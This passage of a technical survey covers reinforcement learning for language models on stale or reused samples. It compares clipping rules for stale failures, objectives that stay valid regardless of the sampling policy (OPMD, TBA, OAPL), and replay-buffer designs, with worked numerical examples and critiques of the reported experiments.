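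Meituan's *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) addresses failures that have become more likely since they were sampled. PPO does not cap the probability ratios for these failures, and in mixture-of-experts models a change in the choice of experts can make the ratios very large. Meituan therefore limits the ratio from above and below for failures, but only from above for successes. It kept this rule for a later model, and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) credits the rule with preventing collapse and maintaining entropy.

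Alibaba's Qwen team replaced the hard limits with a gradual one. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, multiply each token's usual weight ρ by

4p(1 − p), with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(ρ − 1)))

This factor is 1 when ρ = 1 and shrinks as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. The constant τ is 1.0 for successes and 1.05 for failures, so the factor shrinks slightly faster for failures. At a ratio of 3, it is 0.42 for a success and 0.39 for a failure. At a ratio of 0.5, the two factors differ by less than 1%.

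On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, this method stayed stable for longer than GRPO and GSPO. Training was most stable with τ = 1.05 for failures and least stable with 0.95. Surprisingly, this small difference in weights had a visible effect, and repeated runs would be needed to rule out chance. Gao and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete. They argue that penalising one token raises the logits of many irrelevant ones, but because of the squeezing effect, tokens that are already likely gain most. The team used the method to train the Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text.

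Other laboratories distinguish less between successes and failures. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a maximum lag of two training steps and a clipping range that extends further above 1 than below it, so the ratio can move further on successes than on failures before it is clipped. For asynchronous training on coding and search tasks, *GLM-5* (2026) applies the same range of permitted ratios to all tokens, whether they come from successes or failures.

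It is also unclear how much these choices affect the finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adapting the V3.2 pipeline to train specialist models with GRPO, but does not mention the mask in its account of that stage. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all of its gains to better data and training environments.

### The same stale failures under each rule

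Most of these methods keep failures in the training data while the learner is still likely to produce them, and limit stale failures more tightly than stale successes. They differ in how they decide when a failure is too stale.

Two failed answers, each 1,000 tokens long, illustrate the difference. In the first, the learner gives every token 99% of its old probability. The second is the earlier example, in which one token has a ratio of 0.00005 and the rest have a ratio of 1. Both answers are about 20,000 times less likely under the learner than they were before.

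| Method | What it measures | Every token slightly less likely | One token far less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPR | Ratio of the whole answer | Weight 0.00004 | Weight 0.00005 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Average log-ratio | Dropped if δ is below 0.01 | Dropped if δ is below about 0.01 |
| BAPO | Ratio of each token, balance of the batch | All tokens count | 999 tokens count |
| Mu-GRPO | Smallest token ratio | All tokens count | Dropped |
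| SPO | Sign of the advantage | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.2 |
| ASymPO | Average log-probability under the learner | About 2% less weight, if s was 0.5 | About 2% less weight, if s was 0.5 |

TOPR almost ignores both answers, while ASymPO hardly changes the weight of either. Only Mu-GRPO treats them in opposite ways.

None of these rules matches the exact token weights. In the first answer, the ratio of the preceding text is still 0.37 after 100 tokens but only 0.007 after 500. TOPR therefore discards early tokens that are still relevant, and Mu-GRPO keeps late tokens that the learner would rarely reach. In the second answer, only the text before the unlikely token is still relevant. Dropping that text seems to do little harm. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tian and colleagues measured 48.0% when they removed whole answers and 47.6% when they removed only the text after the trigger.

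## Objectives derived without assuming fresh samples

The methods described so far start from an update that is correct for fresh samples and adjust it for stale ones. Other methods start from a target policy and a loss that is smallest at that target, regardless of which policy generated the samples. Stale data may still make learning slow or noisy, but in principle it doesn't change the policy that training converges to.

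### A condition on every pair of answers

The target is the policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π‖q)

The anchor q is a policy that the learner should stay close to, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO rests on the same objective, whose best policy is

π*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

The normaliser Z is the sum of q(y) exp(r(y)/τ) over all possible answers, so nobody can compute it exactly for a language model. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

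r(y) − τ log(π*(y)/q(y)) = τ log Z

and the right-hand side is the same for every answer to a prompt. At the target, the left-hand sides for any two answers must therefore be equal. This consistency condition does not contain Z.

In the two-answer model, if q gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and τ is 0.5, the target gives the correct answer C a probability of 0.88. The left-hand side is 0.72 for both answers, from 1 − 0.28 for C and 0 + 0.72 for the wrong answer W.

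A loss can penalise the squared difference between the two left-hand sides. This loss is zero at the target whether C makes up 90% of the samples or 10%, as long as both answers appear. It also uses the logarithm of a probability ratio, which varies much less than the ratio. The importance weight of 21,000 in the earlier 1,000-token example corresponds to a log-ratio of about 10.

This guarantee applies only to the minimum of the loss. In practice, a model trains on a tiny share of possible answers and cannot satisfy the condition everywhere, so the samples still determine which violations training corrects.

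### From the condition to REINFORCE in one step

Yao and colleagues use this condition to derive REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. Their anchor q is the learner itself just before the update. For K answers to one prompt, they define

aᵢ = rᵢ − τ log(π(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ))

and, up to a constant factor, add up (aᵢ − aⱼ)² over all pairs. Before the first gradient step π equals q, so every log-ratio is zero and the gradient for one pair is

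−2τ (rᵢ − rⱼ) (∇log π(yᵢ) − ∇log π(yⱼ))

Adding the pairs and moving against the gradient gives an update proportional to

(1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇log π(yᵢ)

where r̄ is the group's mean reward. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each success forms a pair with 6 failures and gets a weight of 6/8 = 0.75. Each failure forms a pair with 2 successes and gets −2/8 = −0.25. These are the weights that subtracting the group mean gives.

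The derivation does not depend on which policy generated the answers, and τ affects only the step size. The derivation also holds for agents that use tools over several turns, because the probabilities of the tools' responses appear in both π and q and cancel.

The derivation does not prove that repeated steps lead to the best policy. After each step the anchor moves to the new learner, so the log-ratios return to zero and the penalty never pulls the learner back. In Yao and colleagues' three-answer example, with rewards of (0, 0.8, 1) and samples in proportions of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the logits change by −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042 per update. The second answer's logit grows about three times as fast as the best answer's, and the second answer eventually takes all the probability.

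Minimising the loss fully before moving the anchor would avoid this. Each round of full minimisation multiplies the ratio of the best answer's probability to the second-best's by exp(0.2/τ), or 2.7 at τ = 0.2. If the first anchor has the same proportions as the samples, the best answer starts out one-sixth as likely as the second-best and overtakes it in the second round, even if all the samples keep their original proportions. Two earlier methods, REBEL and CoPG, do minimise the pairwise loss. Yao and colleagues point out that this requires both answers in a pair to be in memory together, which interferes with how training software splits batches.

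### What clipping and importance ratios contribute

If REINFORCE is valid for any samples but lacks a limit on its updates, clipping should matter more than importance ratios. Yao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 8 answers per prompt. In one setting, a synchronisation interval of 16 updates and a further delay of 8 meant that samples were 8 to 23 updates old. Plain REINFORCE collapsed, while GRPO and two simplified versions, one with importance ratios and one without, performed almost identically when all three used the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

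Widening the range to 0.4–3.0, without importance ratios, sped up learning and kept it stable in every setting except one, in which all samples came from the starting model. Raising GRPO's learning rate up to tenfold did not close the gap, so larger steps alone do not explain the improvement.

Another variant removed every token whose ratio fell outside 0.8–1.2, including those that ordinary clipping keeps because their updates move the learner back towards μ. Training improved quickly but tended to collapse later. Restoring the tokens that ordinary clipping keeps, but only when their ratio was below 0.4 or above 3.0, balanced speed and stability better. This supports the view that clipping restrains the policy.

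The evidence that importance ratios are unnecessary is weaker. Within a range of 0.8 to 1.2, most ratios are close to 1, so removing them changes little. This problem is greater in a similar test of GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter model, where the range was only 0.9994 to 1.0008. The learning curves with and without the ratios mostly overlapped, as they would have to if nearly all the weights were 1. These tests also used only per-token or averaged ratios, and Lei and colleagues' results at higher lag suggest that the ratios of the preceding text can still help.

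### Dropping and reweighting samples

Under the usual theory, discarding some failures biases the gradient. The pairwise loss avoids this bias because the consistency condition holds for every pair, and therefore for any subset of answers. Yao and colleagues tried two ways of selecting or weighting samples.

The first method drops failures at random until they no longer outnumber the successes, then recomputes the mean. With 2 of 8 correct, two failures remain and the weights become 0.5 for successes and −0.5 for failures. The second method keeps all the answers but multiplies each one's update by exp(A), where A is its advantage. If A is the reward minus the group mean, the weights in the same example become 1.59 and −0.19. Like AsymRE's lower baseline, this also pushes the model to imitate the sampled answers, but more strongly for better ones.

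On GSM8K, both did about as well as the wide clipping range, with fresh and with stale samples. On a larger maths dataset with a 7-billion-parameter model, the exponential weights reached higher rewards than GRPO at a similar KL divergence from the starting model. Such changes are consistent with the pairwise argument, but it doesn't imply that they will help.

### Kimi's Online Policy Mirror Descent

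Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, keep the anchor fixed for a whole round of updates. Their method, Online Policy Mirror Descent (OPMD), uses the behaviour policy μ as the anchor and resets the optimiser when the anchor moves. It fits each answer separately instead of comparing pairs, so it needs a value for τ log Z and uses the group's mean reward. The resulting loss is

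−(1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) log π(yᵢ) + (τ/2K) Σ (log(π(yᵢ)/μ(yᵢ)))²

The first part is REINFORCE and the second is a penalty that grows with distance from μ. Together they give an answer a weight of r − r̄ − τ log(π/μ). If r̄ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a failed answer starts with a weight of −0.5, which shrinks to zero once the answer is about 150 times less likely than it was under μ. Beyond that point, the update makes the answer more likely again. OPMD therefore avoids lowering the probability of stale failures without limit, and it does so without clipping or importance weights. This is the squared penalty that worked on stale data in Yao and colleagues' tests, where τ was 0.1.

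The mean reward equals τ log Z only in the limit of large τ, and training typically uses a small τ. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what the approximation does. They show that the exact minimum of the loss maximises reward with two penalties, the KL divergence and

(λ/2τ) Σ μ(y) (π(y)/μ(y) − 1)²

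where λ depends on the rewards. The second penalty is particularly sensitive to large increases in probability. With 0/1 rewards and a success rate of p, λ/τ approaches p(1 − p) as τ shrinks, so the penalty remains even when the KL term almost vanishes.

The effect is large on hard prompts. Suppose μ succeeds 10% of the time and τ is 0.1. The target success rate for one round of training is then 99.96% with the exact normaliser, but about 75% with the mean reward. At a starting success rate of 50%, both targets exceed 99%. A cautious target is useful when the only evidence about a hard prompt is a handful of answers. Xu and colleagues report that this approach beat GRPO on mathematical reasoning and was more stable and faster. They also report that Moonshot used it again for its later model Kimi K2.

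### Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony

Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, use the starting model as a permanent anchor. Their method, TBA, takes its loss from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a given score:

(log Z + log π(y) − log q(y) − r(y)/τ)²

TBA estimates log Z by averaging log q − log π + r/τ over the answers to a prompt. The loss is then the variance of the values aᵢ within the group, divided by τ². This is another form of Yao and colleagues' pairwise loss, since the variance is proportional to the sum of squared differences between pairs. But TBA's anchor is fixed, so the target stays the same throughout training and samples of any age can be used. TBA also does not need the probabilities under μ.

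The system uses most of its processors to generate answers and one to train. Weights are refreshed every S updates, so the newest stored answers are at most 2S − 1 updates old. The learner draws answers from this newest batch for some prompts and from any earlier point in training for the rest, favouring some answers based on their reward.

On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with TBA was 1.8% more accurate than one trained with the asynchronous DPO of Noukhovitch and colleagues, and it trained 1.5 times as fast. TBA was also almost 50 times as fast as VinePPO, a PPO variant and the only baseline with comparable accuracy. On the Reddit summarisation task, a 410-million-parameter model trained with TBA won 86% of comparisons, the same as PPO and slightly more than online DPO (85%), and it trained about five times as fast as with asynchronous DPO. All these runs used four GPUs, but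 the baseline results came from earlier papers. TBA also trained on more answers per prompt to reduce noise in the gradient, for example 20 where a comparable method used 4. The speed-ups therefore reflect the whole system and are weak evidence about the effect of the loss alone.

Bartoldson and colleagues also varied the share of prompts that used the newest answers. The summarisation model's win rate was 80% when this share was 60%, 82% at 50%, and 67% at 40%. A model can evidently still learn badly from some data even if its loss has the right minimum for any data. However, lowering the share also increased the share of answers chosen by reward, so the age of the answers may not be the only cause of the drop. For the later conference version, they trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, added a GRPO variant as a baseline, and reported that accuracy stayed high as asynchrony increased.

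### OAPL and a lag of 400 updates

Ritter and colleagues returned to μ as the anchor and tested much longer intervals. Their method, optimal advantage-based policy optimization with lagged inference policy (OAPL), minimises

Σ (β₂ log(π(yᵢ)/μ(yᵢ)) − (rᵢ − V̂))², with V̂ = β₁ log((1/K) Σ exp(rᵢ/β₁))

When the constants β₁ and β₂ both equal τ, V̂ estimates τ log Z and the target policy minimizes the loss. Ritter and colleagues present this estimate as the difference between OAPL and methods that use the group mean, such as Moonshot's.

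The experiments used β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.001, which largely removes that difference. With 2 of 8 answers correct, the group mean is 0.25 and V̂ is 0.36, but a normaliser that matched β₂ would be above 0.99. So OAPL with these settings is close to OPMD with a very small τ and a slightly higher baseline. The penalty still matters because log-ratios add up over long answers. In the same example, the penalty cancels the downward push on a failed answer of 16,000 tokens once the average token has become about 2% less likely.

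Ritter and colleagues used OAPL with S = 50 to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on competition maths. They compared it with GRPO, run with a lag of at most one update and a correction for the mismatch between generation and training software. Each run's best accuracy, averaged over three runs, was higher for OAPL on all three sets of benchmarks at pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10. GRPO's entropy collapsed while OAPL's did not, and OAPL remained stable at S = 100. OAPL's constants were the best of four combinations, while GRPO used a standard clipping range.

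The longest lag was in a programming experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model. The starting model generated 8 answers to every prompt in the training set of DeepCoder, a public model trained with a form of GRPO. After removing prompts for which none of the answers was correct, Ritter and colleagues trained for about 400 updates without refreshing μ. They then generated new answers to 4,000 prompts and trained on them for four passes.

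OAPL's best checkpoint matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 test problems, using about 200,000 samples where DeepCoder used 650,000. Counting each of DeepCoder's shorter early samples as half a sample lowers its total to 580,000. But Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6% and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured. They also did not train GRPO on the same filtered data, so some of the reduction in samples could come from the choice of prompts.

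### What each method needs

| Method | Anchor | Extra probabilities needed | Value used for τ log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-relative REINFORCE | Learner before each update | None | None, cancels between pairs |
| OPMD | μ | Those under μ | Group mean reward |
| TBA | Starting model | Those under the starting model | Group average that includes log-ratios |
| OAPL | μ | Those under μ | Soft average of the group's rewards |

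OPMD and OAPL need stored or recomputed probabilities for every old answer. OAPL takes them directly from the generation software, so its penalty also covers the numerical mismatch between generation and training. TBA can compute the starting model's probabilities at any time, but it must keep that model available, and using it as a permanent anchor limits how far the learner can move. The learner can move further with OPMD and OAPL because their anchor is updated at each refresh.

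All four methods use several answers per prompt, and estimates from a small group can be misleading. Suppose μ solves a prompt 1% of the time and τ is 0.1. The exact value of τ log Z is then 0.54. But 92% of groups of 8 contain no success and give an estimate of 0, while a group with one success gives 0.79. The group mean in these two cases is 0 or 0.125, much closer to its true value of 0.01. Using the group mean therefore gives a steadier estimate but the more cautious target.

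*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) presents a method that treats the model's own logits as estimates of future reward. It can train on one answer per prompt instead of a group, and it uses no importance ratios or clipping. The method provably converges with samples from arbitrary behaviour policies, the kind of guarantee that the one-step derivation of REINFORCE lacks.

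## Reusing stored samples with a replay buffer

A replay buffer stores past samples so that the learner can train on each of them several times. This reduces the number of new samples the model has to generate, but it makes the training data repetitive as well as stale. By contrast, the learner in the M2PO experiments used each answer only once, though every answer was at least 256 updates old.

Researchers have used replay in other kinds of reinforcement learning since the early 1990s, and in 2015 it helped a system called DQN learn to play Atari games. In their survey, Yang and colleagues say that generation takes relatively little compute for language models, because producing an answer requires only forward passes through the model, while classical RL needs resource-intensive interaction with an environment. But whether to generate new samples or reuse old ones depends on how much compute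 generation takes relative to training. According to *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical summary of the main study on the subject, generation can take over 80% of the training budget. At 80%, generating a sample takes four times as much compute as training on it once.

### A buffer between generators and trainers

The main study is *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, which Charles Arnal, the first author of the AsymRE paper, published with Vivien Cabannes and others in 2026. Their pipeline adds a buffer with N places to otherwise ordinary asynchronous training. Generators write answers continuously and add each one to the buffer, replacing the oldest answer once the buffer is full. The trainers draw each batch uniformly at random and leave the answers in the buffer, so later batches can include them again.

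Suppose six generators produce answers exactly as fast as two trainers can process them once. Generating an answer then takes three times as much processor time as training on it. Turning one generator into a trainer cuts the supply of new answers by 17%, but the replay buffer lets the trainers reuse answers, so the third trainer isn't idle. Each answer enters 1.8 batches on average. The same eight processors now make 50% more updates per hour, so each update takes a third less processor time.

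Because samples are drawn at random, some answers are used more often than others. If each answer is used 1.8 times on average, about one in six leaves the buffer without entering any batch, and one in nine enters four or more.

A larger buffer reduces the overlap between successive batches, but its answers are older on average. Generating more answers would make the data fresher and more varied, but it would also use up the compute saved by reusing old ones.

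### The best number of uses per sample

The theory gives the replay ratio u, the average number of uses per sample, that makes the best use of a compute budget. The ratio g is the compute needed to generate a sample divided by the compute needed to train on it once. The staleness horizon H is the number of updates a sample spends in the buffer, and q measures how strongly the samples in the buffer are correlated. If the generators add R samples per update, a batch holds B samples, and the buffer holds N, then u = B/R and H = N/R.

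Measured in units of training on one sample, an update costs B + gR. *RL Experience Replay* gives a bound on the variance of its gradient that is proportional to σ²(H) · (1/B + 1/N + q/R), where σ²(H) is the variance from a single sample and grows with H. The compute needed for a given amount of progress scales with the cost times this variance, and so with

σ²(H) · (1 + u/g) · (1/u + 1/H + q)

More reuse lowers 1/u but raises u/g, because the learner spends more time training on old samples. Multiplying out the two brackets leaves only two terms that depend on u, namely 1/u and (q + 1/H)u/g. Their sum is smallest at

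u = √( g / (q + 1/H) )

With g = 4, q = 0.1 and H = 10, the best replay ratio is √20, or about 4.5. The table shows the compute needed at other ratios under the same conditions.

| Uses per sample | Compute for the same progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 100% |

Using each sample 20 times is no better than using it once, but 2 to 10 uses bring most of the benefit. The run in the first row also uses the buffer, though. Strictly fresh training would have less noise per sample, so the savings over it would be smaller. If generation took only a quarter as much compute as training, the best ratio would be 1.1, and a buffer would bring almost nothing.

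The best horizon depends on how fast old samples become noisy. With the same g and q, the best horizon is about 13 updates if σ grows as H^0.1 and about 2 if σ grows as H^0.25.

The derivation assumes that gradients change smoothly with the parameters and that the bias of a stale gradient is at most proportional to how far the parameters have moved since the model generated the sample. It also assumes a limit on the correlation between samples, which are correlated because the model that generates later answers was trained on earlier ones. Convergence then requires the horizon times the learning rate to stay below a fixed limit, much like the limit on Sη that Song and colleagues measured.

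The formula for u also assumes that the learning rate approaches zero, as would suit a very large compute budget. The learner then hardly changes while a sample is in the buffer, so the bias disappears and only the noise matters. But that bias may be what causes collapse, so the formula could be too optimistic about heavy reuse at practical learning rates. It is more useful for estimating how the best replay ratio scales. For a fixed horizon, the ratio doubles when generation takes four times as much compute.

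### Cheaper training with slower steps

Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-0.6B. With the larger model on the MATH dataset, a well-chosen buffer matched the accuracy of training on fresh samples while using up to about 40% less compute. Each update improved the model slightly less, but the compute saved per update more than made up for this. Larger buffers slowed learning further, made it more stable and sometimes led to higher peak accuracy, but reusing samples too much harmed training.

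*RL Experience Replay* describes the 40% saving as a saving in generation. That is plausible for the split of five generators and three trainers, which needs 44% fewer new answers per update. The split can't save 40% of total compute, because each update uses only a third less compute and achieves slightly less.

The buffer also delayed or prevented collapse, and it improved pass@k for larger k more than it improved pass@1. The proposed explanation is that older answers regularise training by keeping the model from concentrating too quickly on the answers it currently generates.

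This seems to conflict with the experiments in which a higher lag caused collapse. One difference is that a buffer mixes answers from many versions of the model, while each batch in Xu and colleagues' constant-lag runs came from a single old version. A simpler possibility is that a buffer only postpones collapse by slowing learning, as a lower learning rate did in Song and colleagues' runs. Comparing runs with and without a buffer after the learner has moved equally far would show whether replay protects against collapse beyond slowing learning.

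### Keeping successes longer than failures

Since stale failures do the most damage, Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues also tried reserving part of the buffer for correct answers. *RL Experience Replay* reports that this made learning more efficient, and that another variant, which replaced GRPO's loss with AsymRE, made learning more stable at high replay ratios. These results are early, but they are consistent with the argument for treating successes and failures differently.

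In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) stored only correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths for 400 steps, sampled 64 answers to each question from the trained model, and kept the correct ones for questions that had at least two. Then they restarted training from the original model. In this second run, each question had 16 fresh answers and 2 stored ones, and they computed the advantages over all 18.

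The two stored successes matter most on hard questions. If all 16 fresh answers are wrong, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the question. With the stored answers, the mean reward is 0.11, so each success gets a weight of 0.89 and each failure −0.11 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The second run matched the first run's best score on AIME 2024 after 135 steps instead of 380. Peak accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on AIME 2024, from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025, and from 77.0% to 82.2% on AMC 2023. Each AIME gain is equivalent to less than one exam problem. Replaying failures as well brought no measurable improvement, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the wide variety of mistakes models make at different stages.

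RLEP does not save compute overall, because it needs a complete training run before the one it speeds up. Its stored answers also come from a stronger model than the learner, so their success is weak evidence that replaying the learner's own older answers would help.

*ExGRPO* (Zhan et al., 2026) avoids the separate first run by ranking the experience gathered during training, prioritising correct answers and taking entropy into account. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, it reports average gains of 3.5 points on maths and 7.6 points on general benchmarks over training on fresh samples alone.

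### Priorities that go out of date

Uniform drawing treats all stored answers alike. Prioritised replay, a standard technique since 2016, instead draws a sample more often if it seems to have more to teach. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard version fails for language models. A sample's priority stays fixed while the learner changes, so old samples with high priorities continue to dominate the batches. Their method, FreshPER, makes the priority fade:

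priority = |r| · exp(−age/d)

Here r is the reward and d is a constant, usually 500 updates. With d at 500, a sample keeps 82% of its initial priority after 100 updates and 37% after 500. When the buffer is full, it drops the sample with the lowest current priority.

The exponential comes from the effective sample size, which is at most the number of samples times exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the learner and the behaviour policy. If the divergence grows in proportion to sample age, this bound falls exponentially. That assumption would suit a learner that moves at random. If the learner moved steadily in one direction, the divergence would grow roughly with the square of the age, and old samples should lose value faster than the formula predicts.

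The table shows the best score during training. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle scored from −1 to 3, and FrozenLake is a navigation game. The other scores are success rates.

| Task | Parameters | No replay | Standard priorities | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by searching | 7B | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME | 7B | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, simple | 0.5B | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
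| Sokoban, hard | 0.5B | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, text | 0.5B | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 3B | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry with diagrams | 3B | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

FreshPER made two extra updates on stored samples for every update on fresh ones, so part of its lead over training without replay may come from more training. The comparison with standard priorities is fairer, because both versions replay samples and differ only in whether priorities fade as samples age.

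The Sokoban results are surprisingly sensitive to the constant d. The best score was 2.30 with d = 500, 1.50 with d = 1,000 and −0.90 with d = 1,500. Yet even at d = 1,500, a sample loses 28% of its priority after 500 updates, so the way samples are drawn does not change radically. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference is chance. On text FrozenLake, d = 1,000 worked best and 1,500 was nearly as good. On two easy tasks, one of them school maths that the model already solved over 93% of the time, replay helped little or not at all.

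When the priority is the size of the reward, the learner almost never replays failures that score 0, so the method favours successes. But if failures score −1, as they can in Sokoban, a weak model fills the buffer with high-priority failures. Unless their priorities fade, the learner keeps training against these old mistakes, which may explain why standard priorities did so badly in Sokoban.

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead sets each sample's priority by the size of its advantage. In a group with one success among 8 answers, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. A lone failure among seven successes has −2.65. The method therefore replays rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones more often. It draws samples in proportion to the square root of their priority, so the lone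 success is about 2.6 times as likely to be drawn as any one of the failures in its group.

The buffer drops each stored answer after ten training steps, whatever its priority. Every batch includes all the fresh answers that carry a learning signal, plus half as many from the buffer. Plain replay instead draws the whole batch at random from a pool of fresh and stored groups. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five maths benchmarks, with three seeds per model.

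| Model | GRPO | Plain replay | Advantage priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 11.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.9 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8 | 26.9 | 29.4 |

The gains are modest, and the largest is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 2.25 points for the new method on the 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@k improved more, by 6.9 points on that model. A single run of an 8-billion-parameter model with smaller batches showed no gain.

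Further tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model support the age limit. Raising the limit from one step to ten barely changed average accuracy (16.5% to 16.6%) but increased pass@k from 29.6% to 32.4%, so the older samples mainly helped the model solve a wider range of problems. With a limit of 60 steps, accuracy fell to 15.3% and pass@k to 26.7%.

This design generates as many answers per step as GRPO but trains on more of them, so Yoo and colleagues also compared the two at equal training compute on the 4-billion-parameter model. With replay, the model was 0.75 points more accurate on four competition sets, despite training on only 86% as many prompts.

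### Filling the gaps in a batch

DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since they are uninformative, and generates answers to more prompts until the batch is full. A replay buffer can fill the batch with stored samples instead, avoiding the extra generation.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, use two stores. One holds groups of intermediate difficulty from the last three steps, which the learner reuses as they are. The other holds prompts that the model recently failed. Every few steps the current model tries these prompts again, and the new answers enter the batch if enough of them are correct. (The method's name, BAPO, is the same as that of the adaptive clipping method described earlier, but the two are unrelated.)

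They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks and the number of answers generated.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% | 677,000 |
| RePO | 50.5% | 677,000 |
| DAPO | 54.2% | 1,921,000 |
| *Buffer Matters* | 56.0% | 733,000 |

RePO, which mixes stored and fresh answers, did worse here than using no buffer. ReMix, the method from *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge*, also did worse. It combines data from current and past policies and makes more updates per sample. Its score was also 50.5%, but Wan and colleagues took that figure from the original paper, so the conditions may differ.

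On the Countdown number puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.3% with both stores, 51.6% without the reused groups and 47.8% without the retried prompts. GRPO scored 49.4%. Retrying prompts therefore mattered more than reusing groups, but the buffer supplies only the prompt and the current model writes new answers, so retrying isn't sample replay. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the same puzzle, the method and DAPO tied at 68.1%, so the method's advantage there is that it generates fewer answers.

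Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, keep only the reuse of whole groups. Their method, POPO, replaces uninformative groups with the most recent informative ones in the buffer. If 150 of 256 fresh groups are informative, meaning they contain both successes and failures, the learner takes the other 106 from the buffer. The buffer holds at most one batch of groups because the learner never needs more. POPO corrects for staleness with the decoupled objective of Hilton and colleagues.

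Mao and colleagues object to inserting old successes into a fresh group, as RLEP does, because the mean of the mixed group does not estimate any policy's success rate. This makes the advantages hard to interpret. Replaying a whole group avoids this problem, but it can't help with prompts the model has never solved. They report accuracy comparable to that of the best method that generates extra answers, while generating substantially less.

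### Replay to keep processors busy

In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) built a training system in which the share of replay varies with the supply of new answers. If the generators fall behind, the trainer fills the batch with answers it has already used instead of waiting. To limit the risk, the system caps used answers at half of a batch, halves the weight of their loss, and excludes any answer more than one model version old.

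If half the batch is replayed, the half weight reduces its influence on the update to a third. Tian and colleagues justify this with a bound on the error of the gradient. Let a be the influence of the replayed half, v the variance of each half, and b the bias from staleness. The bound is

(1 − a)²v + a²(v + b²)

The error bound is smallest at a = v/(2v + b²), which is one third if b² = v. The error is then 0.67v, compared with v if the learner ignored the replayed half. A batch of only new answers would reduce the error to 0.5v but require generating twice as many answers. The bound also assumes that the errors of the two halves are uncorrelated, even though the learner has already trained on the replayed answers.

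ReFlow's throughput was 1.19 to 2.06 times that of other systems on maths tasks and 1.07 to 1.92 times on coding tasks in which the model revises its program repeatedly. Throughput includes every token the trainer processes, so a replayed answer raises it as much as a new one. Time to reach a given reward is a better test. ReFlow was also faster on that measure, and its final training reward was similar to the other systems'. With an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 processors, its trainers were idle 15.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% in an asynchronous system without replay.

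But ReFlow also moves processors between generation and training during the run and schedules requests more efficiently. The experiments do not separate the effects of these changes from that of replay.

### When plain replay works

The designs differ in how long they keep an answer and how many new answers the learner still trains on. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues tested the uniform buffer in the last row.

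| Design | What it stores | When a sample leaves | New data in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEP | Successes from an earlier run | Never | 16 of 18 answers |
| FreshPER | All answers | When its faded priority is lowest | One update in three |
| Advantage priorities | Answers from mixed groups | After 10 steps | Two thirds of each batch |
| *Buffer Matters* | Informative groups, hard prompts | Groups after 3 steps, prompts when newer ones displace them | Varies |
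| POPO | Informative groups | When newer groups displace it | All informative groups |
| ReFlow | All answers | When more than one version old | At least half of each batch |
| Uniform buffer | All answers | When newer answers displace it | About 1/H of each batch |

The uniform buffer guarantees the least new data, yet it saved compute, while similar designs failed in other studies. Yoo and colleagues tested plain replay with a pool that covered the current step and up to ten earlier ones, so only about 9% of a batch was new. Those runs generated as many answers as GRPO, so replay slowed learning without saving compute. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues generated fewer answers and compared runs at equal compute, where replay can be worthwhile even if the model learns less per step.

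That does not explain every failure. Tian and colleagues found that reusing a fixed share of the previous step's samples slowed Qwen3-4B's learning, in both time and steps, and lowered its final performance. Those samples were very recent, so an age limit alone does not make replay safe. The best amount of reuse probably depends on the learning rate, the number of updates per step and the loss.

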